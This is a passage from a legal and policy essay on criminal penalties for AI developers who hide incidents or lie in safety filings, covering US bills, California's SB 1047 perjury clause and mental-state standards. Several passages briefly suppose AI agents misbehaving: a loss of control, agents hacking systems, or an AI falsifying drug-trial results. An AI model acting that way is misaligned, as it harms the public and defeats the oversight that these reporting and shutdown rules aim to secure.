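Hawley and Murphy's bill would do little for anyone who wants to learn about incidents early. As MeriTalk describes it, the bill punishes the damage without requiring a company to report it. The threat of prosecution could make companies more reluctant to disclose what their agents had done. Painter asked the senators for more public information on what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work, and when agents misbehave. Several senators supported him, but the hearing closed without agreement on what to do next. According to Roll Call's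 *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley's call for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

Members of Congress have agreed more readily on criminal penalties when the victims are children. Another Hawley bill, the GUARD Act, would make it a crime for a company's chatbot to engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them towards self-harm or violence. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley. The senators who voted for it evidently had no general objection to prosecuting AI companies. The harms it covers are also easier to recognise than an increase in catastrophic risk, which requires a judgement about how dangerous a model might become.

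### Building a banned system

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence, unveiled in September 2026, has the longest proposed sentence, up to 20 years for some violations. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the ban would be permanent, while work on the most advanced systems would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. Some employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the bill.

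The ban would be hard to enforce without reliable test results. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A calculator exceeds human ability at arithmetic, so a court would have to decide how many kinds of thinking the first part of the definition covers. A prosecutor could not safely demonstrate the capability described in the second part. The best evidence would probably be the developer's own tests, and a possible 20-year sentence would give the people who ran them a strong reason to stop testing or hide the results.

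Sanders and Casar's bill would require approval before deployment, which would help because a developer would have to show the new department something before selling a model. The requirement would help less with a system that a company trained in secret for its own use, so the bill depends on honest reporting at least as much as milder bills do. The Los Angeles Times reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

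### Bills that rely on money

In September 2025 Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a testing bill without a prison term. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would require every developer above a computing threshold to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before putting a model on the market. A developer that broke the rules would owe at least $1 million a day. The minimum matters because most of the other bills and laws set only a maximum, which leaves a court or regulator free to choose a token sum.

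The AI Kill Switch Act would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's daily maximum for defying an emergency order. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed it after the Hugging Face attack. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most advanced models and to report serious incidents. According to a POLITICO article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI and generally covers models that cost at least $100 million in computing to develop.

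Lieu and Moran's bill would also require companies to preserve evidence after an incident, including the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of what the model was doing), according to another article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. This might help enforcement as much as the money would. An investigator who suspects a company knew of an incident weeks before reporting it needs records from those weeks. But a company that has already retrained the model and deleted its logs can say it no longer has them.

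Anthropic's draft bill would leave emergency shutdowns to a federal judge, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order them. That choice affects the need for a new crime, because an executive who kept a model running after a judge suspended it could be jailed for contempt even if Congress wrote no criminal clause.

### Where the prison terms fall

None of these bills had become law by early October 2026. For each measure, the table lists the consequence of a missing report separately from the conduct that could lead to prison.

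| Measure | Penalty for not reporting | Conduct that could bring prison | Mental state required for prison | Maximum term | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, under the Defense Production Act | Criminal: $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Refusing to supply required information | Wilful | 1 year | Revoked January 2025 |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Criminal, fine only: C$10 million or 3% of revenue | Releasing a system that then causes serious harm (among others) | Knowing or reckless | 5 years less a day | Died January 2025 |
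| S. 5616 | Civil: $1 million a day | Releasing a banned model | Knowing | 10 years | Lapsed January 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Civil: $1 million per violation per day | Breaking an emergency order | Wilful | 10 years | In House committees |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | No reporting duty in published accounts | Lacking safeguards against hacking by agents, or running an agent that does damage | For developers, knew or had reason to know of the hacking ability | Not given in published accounts | Introduced by October 2026 |
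| Sanders-Casar bill | Not given in published accounts | Some violations of the ban and related rules | Not given in published accounts | 20 years | Unveiled September 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | At least $1 million a day for breaking the testing rules | None | – | – | Introduced September 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Civil: up to $20 million a day | None in published accounts | – | – | Announced July 2026 |

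Only Biden's order put people at risk of prison for withholding information, and it did so through an existing statute. Three bills (Canada's, S. 5616 and the FRONTIER Act) included both a reporting duty and a prison term, but the prison term did not apply to failures to report. California's vetoed SB 1047 was a partial exception, since an early version would have made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

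Making it a crime to disobey an order, but not to fail to report, protects people who miss a deadline or misjudge what counts as an incident. It also means that a developer that stays silent may never face the harshest penalties, because a government can order a model's suspension only if it has learned that the model is dangerous, and the developer is often the first to know. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue hid a loss of control for a year. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could owe about $365 million for the missing report, less than 2% of its revenue, and its executives would risk no prison term under the bill. If it reported promptly, the government might order it to shut down its most profitable model, and disobeying that order would be a crime.

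The problem is smaller for the very largest developers. The FRONTIER Act would make them hire an independent verifier, a licensed outside organisation that must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers would have no such verifier. Lawmakers could address those cases by making it a crime to deliberately hide facts that a person knows would justify an emergency order, without criminalising every late form.

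## Why lawmakers have held back

Lawmakers seldom explain why a bill has no criminal penalty. The best record of their reasons comes from California, where Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required AI developers to certify their safety work under penalty of perjury. Wiener dropped that clause in August after a summer of lobbying, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. Many of the arguments made that summer have recurred in later debates. Lawmakers stated some of them publicly, while others come from companies or from commentators guessing at why lawmakers voted as they did.

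### What developers would have sworn to

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the bill's March 2024 version, which applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before training such a model, a developer had to consider whether it could reasonably rule out the model having a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties. If so, the developer certified this under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Otherwise, the developer could still train the model but had to protect its weights, build in a way to shut it down, follow a written safety plan and certify compliance every year. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the yearly certificate.

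In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, startup founder Chris Lengerich objected that nobody could know a model's capabilities before training it. Business groups called the requirement a catch-22. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that developers only had to say whether they could rule out the danger, and that most would probably have to answer no. An honest developer would then have taken on the bill's other duties without swearing to anything it did not know.

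The question was still an odd one to ask about a model that did not exist, and a second committee removed it in June. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), every developer of a covered model would now have to assess the model's risks, and the bill would cover only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. The bill kept the yearly certificate, in which a senior officer would have to describe the harm the model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that the company's safety plan would fail to prevent it.

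Perjury in California is a felony that carries two to four years in custody. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), from the Washington think tank Brookings, explains that a prosecutor must show that the defendant wilfully stated something as true while knowing it was false. An officer of an AI company would commit perjury if she swore that her testers found no sign that a model could help build a weapon when she knew their report described such signs. If the testers missed the ability and she believed them, she would not be guilty, even if someone later used the model to build the weapon.

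An officer who swears to something without checking it faces more legal risk, because California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood. Swearing that "this model cannot help anyone build a weapon" would have been riskier than swearing that "our tests found no such ability". A competent lawyer would have recommended the second wording, which is also more accurate.

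### The claim that founders would go to jail

Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organised the best-known letter against the bill. More than 140 companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported. Another critic, quoted by Brookings, went further and said the Frontier Model Division would have police powers to jail developers for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research".

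These claims were wrong. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the first a scare tactic and said that "good faith mistakes are not perjury". He added that the bill did not cover startups, since few could spend $100 million on training one model. The clause also gave no basis for the fear that researchers would be arrested for publishing open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. An executive would sign the certificate, and a researcher who published a model would not have sworn to anything.

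The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made a better argument. Its *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha* had already described the risk more carefully than Y Combinator did, warning only that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new agency could mean jail for perjury. In its reply to Wiener, a16z (2024) conceded that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct, but objected to what officers would have to swear to. Terms such as the "magnitude" of harms a model "may reasonably cause" require judgement, and an officer might worry that a prosecutor would later treat the omission of some remote danger as a lie.

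According to a16z, lawyers would respond to a perjury penalty by telling companies to list every risk they could think of, and the important warnings would get lost. The firm cited research on financial reporting which found that, past a certain point, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. That research did not test the effect of a perjury penalty, but the mechanism is plausible because omitting a risk from a certificate could hurt an officer much more than listing an extra one.

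A narrower certificate would have met much of this objection. The officer would have sworn only to facts in the company's own files: which tests the company ran, what scores the model got and whether the list of tests was complete. The state would have lost her sworn opinion on how dangerous the model was, but it could still have asked for that opinion in an unsworn part of the report.

Brookings mentions another worry, that an ambitious prosecutor might use the perjury clause against a company for his own purposes. It responds that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even less often, because intent is so hard to prove. This reassures defendants but weakens the case for the clause. Brookings therefore thinks removing the clause might make little practical difference, though it suggests that lying about protections against a catastrophe might deserve a criminal penalty even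 if prosecutors seldom used it.

### Why Wiener gave it up

Wiener announced his amendments on August 15, 2024. Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments replaced "certifications" with "statements", which developers would send to the Attorney General without swearing to them. Calvin said the bill now created no new criminal liability, and that existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would apply instead.

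Wiener said the changes addressed concerns from Anthropic and many others, according to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*. But Anthropic's main published request had been different. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reports that the company wanted the bill to hold developers responsible for catastrophes they caused and to drop enforcement before any harm occurred. Brookings infers that false claims about the bill, including those about jail, generated some of the opposition that Wiener was trying to accommodate. That is reasonable, but the record does not show how much the perjury clause mattered compared with everything else he changed on the same day.

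The amendment that Anthropic did request probably weakened the reporting duties more than the loss of perjury did. As Calvin describes it, the amendment limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Those penalties could be large. A first violation could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's computing power, or $10 million if that power cost $100 million. But if a company lied in its statement and an employee exposed the lie before anything went wrong, the company might have owed nothing under SB 1047, and the state would have had to rely on the older laws about false documents.

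Removing the criminal penalty won over few opponents. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, a hostile commentary, conceded that the bill had improved most on criminal liability but kept attacking the bill. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said the amendments seemed "more about optics than substance", the Los Angeles Times reported. On the day Wiener announced them, eight Democrats from California's delegation to the US House asked Newsom to veto the bill. Anthropic did become more favorable, and its chief executive wrote to Newsom a week later that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he said the company was not certain.

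Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them. The bill's perjury clause cannot have been his reason, because lawmakers had removed it six weeks earlier.

### Safety tests have no settled standard

Lawmakers as well as companies objected that developers could not know what the law expected of them. The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 1047 made developers follow "industry best practices" when nobody had agreed what these were, and a16z objected that there were no standard safety benchmarks. The California Senate Judiciary Committee supported the bill's aims but called some of the bill's language "arguably overly vague" and said that both prosecutors and developers would need concrete standards. Wiener answered that he had left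 the guidance open on purpose because the field was changing too fast for a statute to list the right tests.

This is a strong argument against making it a crime to test a model badly. Two competent teams could disagree about how many attempts to give a model or how hard to push it, and a jury would have no accepted standard for choosing between them. (The courts' own rules on vague criminal laws add a legal obstacle.)

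The lack of standard tests is a weak argument against punishing a developer for lying about a result. If a model succeeded in six attempts out of ten and the company reports one success, the report is false whether or not anyone else uses that test. The argument is stronger for omissions, because a developer may run thousands of tests before a release and, without a standard, has to guess which results a regulator would consider important. A law could reduce the guesswork by requiring developers to report any result that crosses a threshold they set in their own safety plans.

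### Researchers and small companies would take fright

Elected officials mostly expressed this worry about liability in general. In a letter to Wiener that the House Science Committee Democrats published, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that holding the original developer responsible for what others did with a model would lead companies to stop releasing open-source models and hurt small firms that build on them. The companies and investors tied the worry to prison. a16z said it knew of no earlier law that made software developers certify the risks of their products to a government under penalty of perjury, let alone before selling them. It expected this requirement to discourage AI work in California and help big technology companies, which can afford the lawyers.

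The weight of this concern depends on who has to sign the certificate. Wiener's bill set a threshold of $100 million in training costs, which excluded almost every startup at the time. a16z disputed this, pointing out that several AI companies it funds had raised well over $100 million and that the bill then covered some modified versions of large models regardless of what the modification cost. The August amendments addressed the second point by exempting anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying a model. A startup that spends more than $100 million training a single model can afford a lawyer to review one certificate a year.

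Engineers would not sign the certificate, but they would write the test reports that it summarised, and a prosecutor investigating an executive would start with those reports. An engineer who knows this may write less down. The threat of prosecution would then reduce the information available inside the company as well as outside it, which is a more serious harm than a founder's legal bill. Nobody in the SB 1047 debate offered much evidence on whether people in other industries have reacted this way.

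### Existing law already covers it

Both sides have argued from existing law. When Wiener's sponsors dropped the perjury penalty, they relied on existing law to deal with false documents. a16z argued that California had little to add because federal law already makes it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or launch large cyberattacks. In September 2026, President Donald Trump said that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new rules for AI.

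The criminal laws a16z listed punish the attacker. They would apply to a terrorist who used a model to make a pathogen, but a developer that had hidden a test showing its model could help him would be guilty only if it had done something more, such as knowingly assisting him. Laws against lying to the government deal fairly well with false reports but poorly with missing ones, because they generally require a false statement or the concealment of something the company was legally required to reveal. Under California's present law, a developer often has no duty to reveal a dangerous result about a model it has not released.

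### A bill with prison terms is harder to pass

Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of Wiener's changes might make SB 1047 more likely to pass. California lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty in SB 53, the law that succeeded SB 1047, for much the same reason. If lawmakers think a reporting duty with a modest fine is much better than no duty at all, they have good reason to give up the prison term first.

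The voting record does not clearly show that lawmakers are reluctant to impose criminal penalties. California's Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 while the perjury clause was still in it. The organised campaign against the bill came later, when it was in the Assembly and companies had begun to take it seriously. A US Senate committee also unanimously approved the GUARD Act, on chatbots and children, which included criminal penalties.

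In Congress, even bills with no prison terms have struggled. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Senate negotiators from both parties were discussing a duty on AI companies to take reasonable precautions. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof of compliance and send in government auditors. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections.

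Even after the elections, Democrats will not have enough votes to pass most bills alone or override a veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that from January 2027 they will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a veto would require about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to join the Democrats. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) therefore calls the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

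Few of the plans Democrats announced in November involve prosecution. Senator John Hickenlooper's priorities, as reported in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, are outside evaluation of models, protection against national security threats and clear rules for holding companies accountable. When someone on X suggested televised trials of technology executives, Senator Ed Markey replied with a joke about how many subpoenas his party would print. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster. Democrats won full control of six more states, and state bills don't need Trump's signature.

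### Lobbying and competition with China

Opponents of SB 1047 said it would help China. Transformer reported that a16z ran a campaign website that claimed the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" and supplied a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. In its letter to Wiener, the firm said Chinese companies were catching up fast and developers would leave California to escape the law. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* likewise warned of damage to the state's economy and America's lead.

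Wiener replied that developers could not avoid the bill by moving, because it applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. He also noted that the large laboratories had already promised the White House they would test their models. If they were keeping that promise, a duty to report the results truthfully would barely slow them down in any race.

Criminal penalties would be hard to enforce against Chinese developers, a problem that neither side discussed much. California can fine a Chinese developer that sells in the state and block its sales if it doesn't pay. Arresting its executives is much harder because China does not extradite its own citizens. A prison term would therefore apply mainly to people in the United States and friendly countries. It would still serve a purpose, because most of the leading developers are American, but it would make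 the law stricter for them than for their Chinese rivals.

Commentators often say that lobbying is the real reason AI laws have no criminal penalties. The history of SB 1047 partly supports this, because companies attacked the bill's criminal-liability clause, Wiener removed it, and he credited companies for the amendments. But these events don't show that he gave in on a clause he still thought was right, since he may have decided that a provision prosecutors would rarely use was not worth the trouble it caused.

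### Washington's policy against regulatory crimes

Executive Order 14294, which Trump signed in May 2025, declares a general federal policy against prosecuting people for breaking agency regulations that carry criminal penalties. Under the order, prosecution is most appropriate for people who know what a rule requires and choose to break it, causing or risking substantial public harm. The order also disfavours strict liability and directs agencies to state in new rules which violations are crimes and what state of mind a prosecutor must prove.

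The order is consistent with lawmakers' reluctance to attach criminal penalties to AI reporting rules, but it explains little of that reluctance. It came nine months after Wiener removed the perjury clause, and it binds neither Congress nor the states. It would matter most if Congress made it a crime to break reporting rules and left the Department of Commerce to write them. The department would then have to define the crime narrowly, and prosecutors could cite the order as a reason to prefer civil penalties for careless or late reports. Even then the order might not apply, because it exempts the enforcement of laws and regulations related to national security or defence, and the government could argue that this exemption covers rules about AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks.

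Someone who deliberately hid a deadly incident would in any case be close to the kind of offender the order considers fit for prosecution.

### The case for prosecution

Supporters of criminal penalties begin with AI executives' own warnings about their products. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted. In September 2026, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic said that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

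A 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that executives who believe this and press ahead without proper safeguards should face prison. It sets extinction aside and considers smaller disasters, such as an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes, or one that falsifies the results of a drug trial. It argues that companies should pay for such harm and that the people who run them should risk spending much of their lives in prison, because they are endangering others for money. The piece also argues against relying on regulators, on the practical ground that the people now running federal departments can't be trusted, and favors having state prosecutors use existing laws.

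The piece compares reckless AI development to drunk driving, which the law punishes because it makes an accident far more likely. Prosecutors can charge a drunk driver who has hit nobody because most American states set a legal limit of 0.08% blood alcohol, which a machine can measure. AI has no agreed testing standard equivalent to that limit, so it would be harder to prosecute a developer before a disaster. Prosecution would be easier after a disaster, but the prosecutor would still have to show that an executive knowingly ignored a serious risk from the particular model involved. A general statement that AI might be dangerous would probably not be enough.

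Using executives' warnings to help convict them also gives them a reason to stop calling their products dangerous. This could make safety reports less candid, since they largely list the ways in which a product is dangerous. A law could limit this effect by counting honest disclosure in the executive's favour and keeping the harshest penalties for those who knew of a danger and hid it.

Senator Bernie Sanders draws a comparison with nuclear weapons instead. The 20-year maximum sentence in his bill to ban superintelligence resembles existing penalties for unlawfully developing such weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Could Face 20 Years In Jail* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) says the penalty would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside companies, who break the law recklessly. If superintelligence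 is as dangerous as Sanders believes, 20 years is not excessive, and a fine that a company can pay out of revenue would be absurdly light. But people who doubt the danger will find the sentence far too harsh, so the comparison persuades mainly those who already agree with him about the risk.

Both arguments concern people who build or run dangerous systems. Hardly anyone in these debates has argued for prison simply because a company failed to file a report. The closest argument is Wiener's defence of his perjury clause, which does not depend on how dangerous AI becomes. He pointed out that Californians already risk a perjury charge if they lie on a tax return or a driving licence application. It is hard to see why an executive who lies to the state about whether a model can help make a biological weapon should risk less. But this argument covers only people who make a sworn statement, so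 it does not apply to an executive who files nothing.

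## What a prosecutor would have to prove, and what is already a crime

When an executive lies in a filing to a government office, a prosecutor can show the jury that document. There is no such document when a company files nothing, so a law that makes this a crime has to define what the company should have filed. Suppose a legislature made it an offence for a large frontier developer to fail to submit its safety test results. A prosecutor would have to prove that the law required the developer to submit a particular result, that the result existed, that the developer didn't submit it by the deadline, and that the defendant had the state of mind the offence requires. To convict a person as well as the company, the prosecutor would also have to show why that person is legally responsible for the company's failure.

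### The missing result

Criminal law seldom punishes people for doing nothing. In most American states, a passer-by who watches a stranger drown commits no crime, but a lifeguard on duty might, because she has a legal duty to help. An offence of failing to report likewise requires a clear duty to report, and the defendant must have had a fair chance to know about it. In 1957 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had lived in Los Angeles without registering as a convicted felon, because nothing had alerted her to the duty. A frontier developer with a legal department could hardly make that argument, but a junior engineer charged personally might.

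Lawyers would probably argue most about what counts as a result. A finished report is easy to identify because it has a date, an author and a conclusion. But if the law covered only finished reports, a company could avoid it by never finishing one. If the law also covered every note in a researcher's notebook, it would include such things as a record of a single conversation in which the model gave a good answer about a pathogen, with a reminder to check again. The regulator would receive too many trivial notes, and anyone who forgot to send one would be breaking the law.

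Abandoned tests are even harder cases. Suppose engineers plan ten attempts at a hacking test, watch the model succeed in the first three, and stop. They may have stopped because they found that someone had left the answers on the test machine, which would make the successes mean little, or because they disliked the results. The test logs could look the same in both cases.

A legislature could avoid much of this by requiring developers to log each test before running it and to report any result that crosses a stated danger threshold, with space to explain any doubts about the test. The prosecutor would then only have to prove that a logged test crossed the threshold and the developer did not report it, and the jury would not have to decide whether the test was any good.

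A reporting deadline can also limit the time available to prosecute, because prosecutors must charge most federal crimes within five years. In 1970 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had never registered for the draft, because his offence was complete when the registration deadline passed, more than five years before prosecutors charged him. An executive who hid a test result for six years could make the same argument unless the legislature specified that the offence continues until someone files the report.

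### Four states of mind

American federal law has no standard definitions of a guilty mind. Foster (2021), in *Mens Rea*, a report for Congress's research service, counts dozens of different terms, many of them undefined. Four standards matter most for a reporting offence:

- Strict liability: the prosecutor proves only that a report was due and did not arrive. A company whose filing bounced back from a full mailbox would be guilty.
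- Negligence: a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have noticed the problem. A company that kept no list of its tests and lost track of a dangerous result would be guilty.
- Knowledge: the defendant was aware of the facts, here that the result existed and that nobody had filed it. She need not have known that the law required a report.
- Wilfulness: in most uses, the defendant also knew that staying silent was unlawful, though she need not have been able to name the statute.

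Legislators do not always specify a mental state. The Heritage Foundation's *Without Intent Revisited* describes an earlier study in which Heritage and an association of defence lawyers examined 446 criminal offences proposed in one Congress and judged that 57% lacked an adequate mental-state requirement. Both groups campaign for stricter requirements, so others might have counted fewer. Foster explains that when a statute names no mental state, courts ordinarily presume that Congress intended one, and typically require the defendant to have known at least some of the facts that made the conduct wrong. According to Legis1, H.R. 59, a bill in the current Congress, would make knowledge the default for every element of such an offence.

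Courts make an exception for "public welfare" offences, which they treat as strict liability when the statute names no mental state. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* gives explosives and toxic substances as typical subjects, since anyone who handles them should expect regulation. A frontier model might qualify for the same reason. But courts also consider the severity of the penalty, and would be reluctant to read strict liability into an offence that carried ten years in prison. They would therefore probably treat an AI reporting offence that named no mental state as strict liability only if the penalty were small.

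If Congress left the details to the Department of Commerce, the department's rule would normally have to follow President Trump's order, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*. Under the order, the department should specify the mental state required for each element of the offence. For example, it should say whether an executive must have known only that a test result existed, or also that the result crossed the danger threshold.

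Even the meaning of "wilfully" can be disputed, as Steve Bannon's case showed. Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, refused to give documents or testimony to the congressional committee investigating the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. He said that, on his lawyers' advice, he was waiting for lawmakers to resolve Trump's claim that some of the information was privileged. If acting wilfully requires knowing that one is breaking the law, honest reliance on a lawyer should matter. But the trial court barred that defence, and the appeals court in Washington relied on its own precedents about congressional subpoenas in calling his lawyers' advice "no defense at all".

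Bannon served four months in prison. *Supreme Court clears path for Trump's DOJ to dismiss criminal case* (Fritze, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Supreme Court let the Justice Department drop the case, at the department's request. The meaning of "wilfully" in such cases remains open. A legal memo concluding that an AI company's executives need not report a doubtful test might protect them under the usual meaning, but not under the one applied to Bannon. Legislators can prevent that uncertainty by writing into the offence whether the defendant must have known that the law required a report.

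### Who answers for the company

In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to John Park, the president of Acme Markets, about unsanitary conditions in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Prosecutors later charged Acme and Park because rodents had contaminated food in Acme's Baltimore warehouse. According to the judgment reproduced in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *White-Collar Crimes* (2016), Acme had about 36,000 employees and 874 shops, and Park could not have inspected every shelf. He testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The company pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Park, who paid a $50 fine on each of five counts.

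The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). The majority held that the food law required managers to look for violations and fix them and, above all, to put measures in place to prevent them. Prosecutors had to show only that Park had the authority and responsibility to deal with the violation, not that he took part in it. The 1970 letter helped defeat his claim that he could rely on his staff, because largely the same people looked after both warehouses. Under this rule, known as the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive can still avoid conviction if he was powerless to prevent the violation.

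An AI executive would be in much the same position as Park if he had been warned once that alarming test results were not reaching the regulator and had left the same people in charge. But courts have applied the doctrine mainly to food, drugs and pollution, so a legislature that wanted it to cover AI should say so in the statute. Convictions under the doctrine also usually bring light sentences. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for two egg producers whose eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak, although the government conceded that neither had known the eggs were contaminated. A ten-year sentence for someone who did not know about the violation would be much harder to defend in court.

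Convicting the company raises a different problem. Under federal law, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. But perhaps no single employee knows enough to be guilty. For example, a test engineer may know the model's score but not the legal threshold, while a compliance officer may know the threshold but never see the score.

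A federal appeals court in Boston considered this problem in 1987. A customer of the Bank of New England had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the reports that federal law required. The court let the jury add together what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. It also accepted that flagrant indifference to the reporting rules could show wilfulness. Other courts have been more cautious, especially about intent, because combining what two employees innocently knew does not show that anyone decided to hide something. A prosecutor could therefore use the Boston approach more easily to prove an AI developer's knowledge than its wilfulness.

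### One alarming result under four laws

Suppose a law requires a large developer to submit any test result that crosses a danger threshold within 30 days, and lets prosecutors charge anyone who causes the company to miss the deadline. A safety lead finds that an unreleased model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon. She sends the result to her manager, who is responsible for filing. He replies that the test was flawed because the graders knew which answers came from the model, and tells her to repeat it next quarter. Nobody files the result, and the chief executive never hears about it.

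| Mental state in the law | Safety lead | Manager | Chief executive | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Not guilty, unless the law covers everyone who handled the result | Guilty | Guilty if the Park doctrine applies and he could have prevented the failure | Guilty |
| Negligence | Not guilty | Guilty if a careful manager would have checked before dismissing the test | Guilty if a careful executive would have arranged to see disputed results | Guilty if someone responsible was careless |
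| Knowledge | Not guilty | Guilty if the law covers disputed results; otherwise it depends on whether he believed his own objection | Not guilty | Guilty if the manager is |
| Wilfulness | Not guilty | Guilty only if he knew the law required a report | Not guilty | Probably guilty only if the manager is |

The safety lead did what the public would want her to do, and a sensible law would not make her criminally liable. A carelessly written strict liability law could, for instance if it covered "any person involved in the test".

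Under the knowledge standard, whether the manager is guilty depends on how the law defines a result. If the definition includes results that the company disputes, he had the required knowledge and should have put his criticism of the graders in the report. If it covers only valid results, the prosecutor must prove that he did not believe his own criticism. Because the criticism is reasonable, this would be hard to prove without an email in which he admitted making it up.

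Under the wilfulness standard, the outcome could depend on one sentence the manager wrote. If he wrote "legal says this one doesn't count", a jury should probably acquit him. If he wrote "once this is in a report we have to send it to the state", the prosecutor would have most of the evidence she needs.

The chief executive is not liable under either of the stricter standards because he never heard of the result. He could still be liable if he had arranged to stay ignorant. Federal courts treat a person as knowing a fact if he believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. An instruction to keep bad biology results out of his inbox could therefore help convict him.

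A knowledge standard with a broad definition of "result" handles this case best. It makes the manager who kept a dangerous finding from the government criminally liable, but not the person who found it or the executive who did not know about it. The drawback is that a manager who thinks a test is worthless commits a crime by withholding the result. But he can easily protect himself by submitting it with a paragraph on why he doubts it.

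### Vague laws and the right to silence

The US Constitution forbids punishment under a criminal law so unclear that ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, or so loose that officials can enforce it however they like. Courts apply this rule more strictly to criminal penalties than to civil ones. A duty to submit "all material safety results" might survive in a civil statute but would be risky in a criminal one, because competent testers disagree about which results are material.

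A fixed reporting threshold for each listed test would be much safer. Requiring wilfulness also helps, because a defendant who knew he was breaking the law can hardly claim he could not understand it. A fixed list would omit dangers nobody has yet thought to test for. Legislators could let an agency update the list, and could use a civil penalty for failing to report important findings outside it.

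Defendants might also object that the law forces them to report their own crimes. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, but the Supreme Court has held since 1906 that companies do not have this right, so a reporting law can require a company to file a report that prosecutors then use to convict it. In 1988 the court added that an employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate him, although prosecutors may not tell the jury that he produced them. An engineer can still refuse to answer an investigator's questions if the answers might incriminate her.

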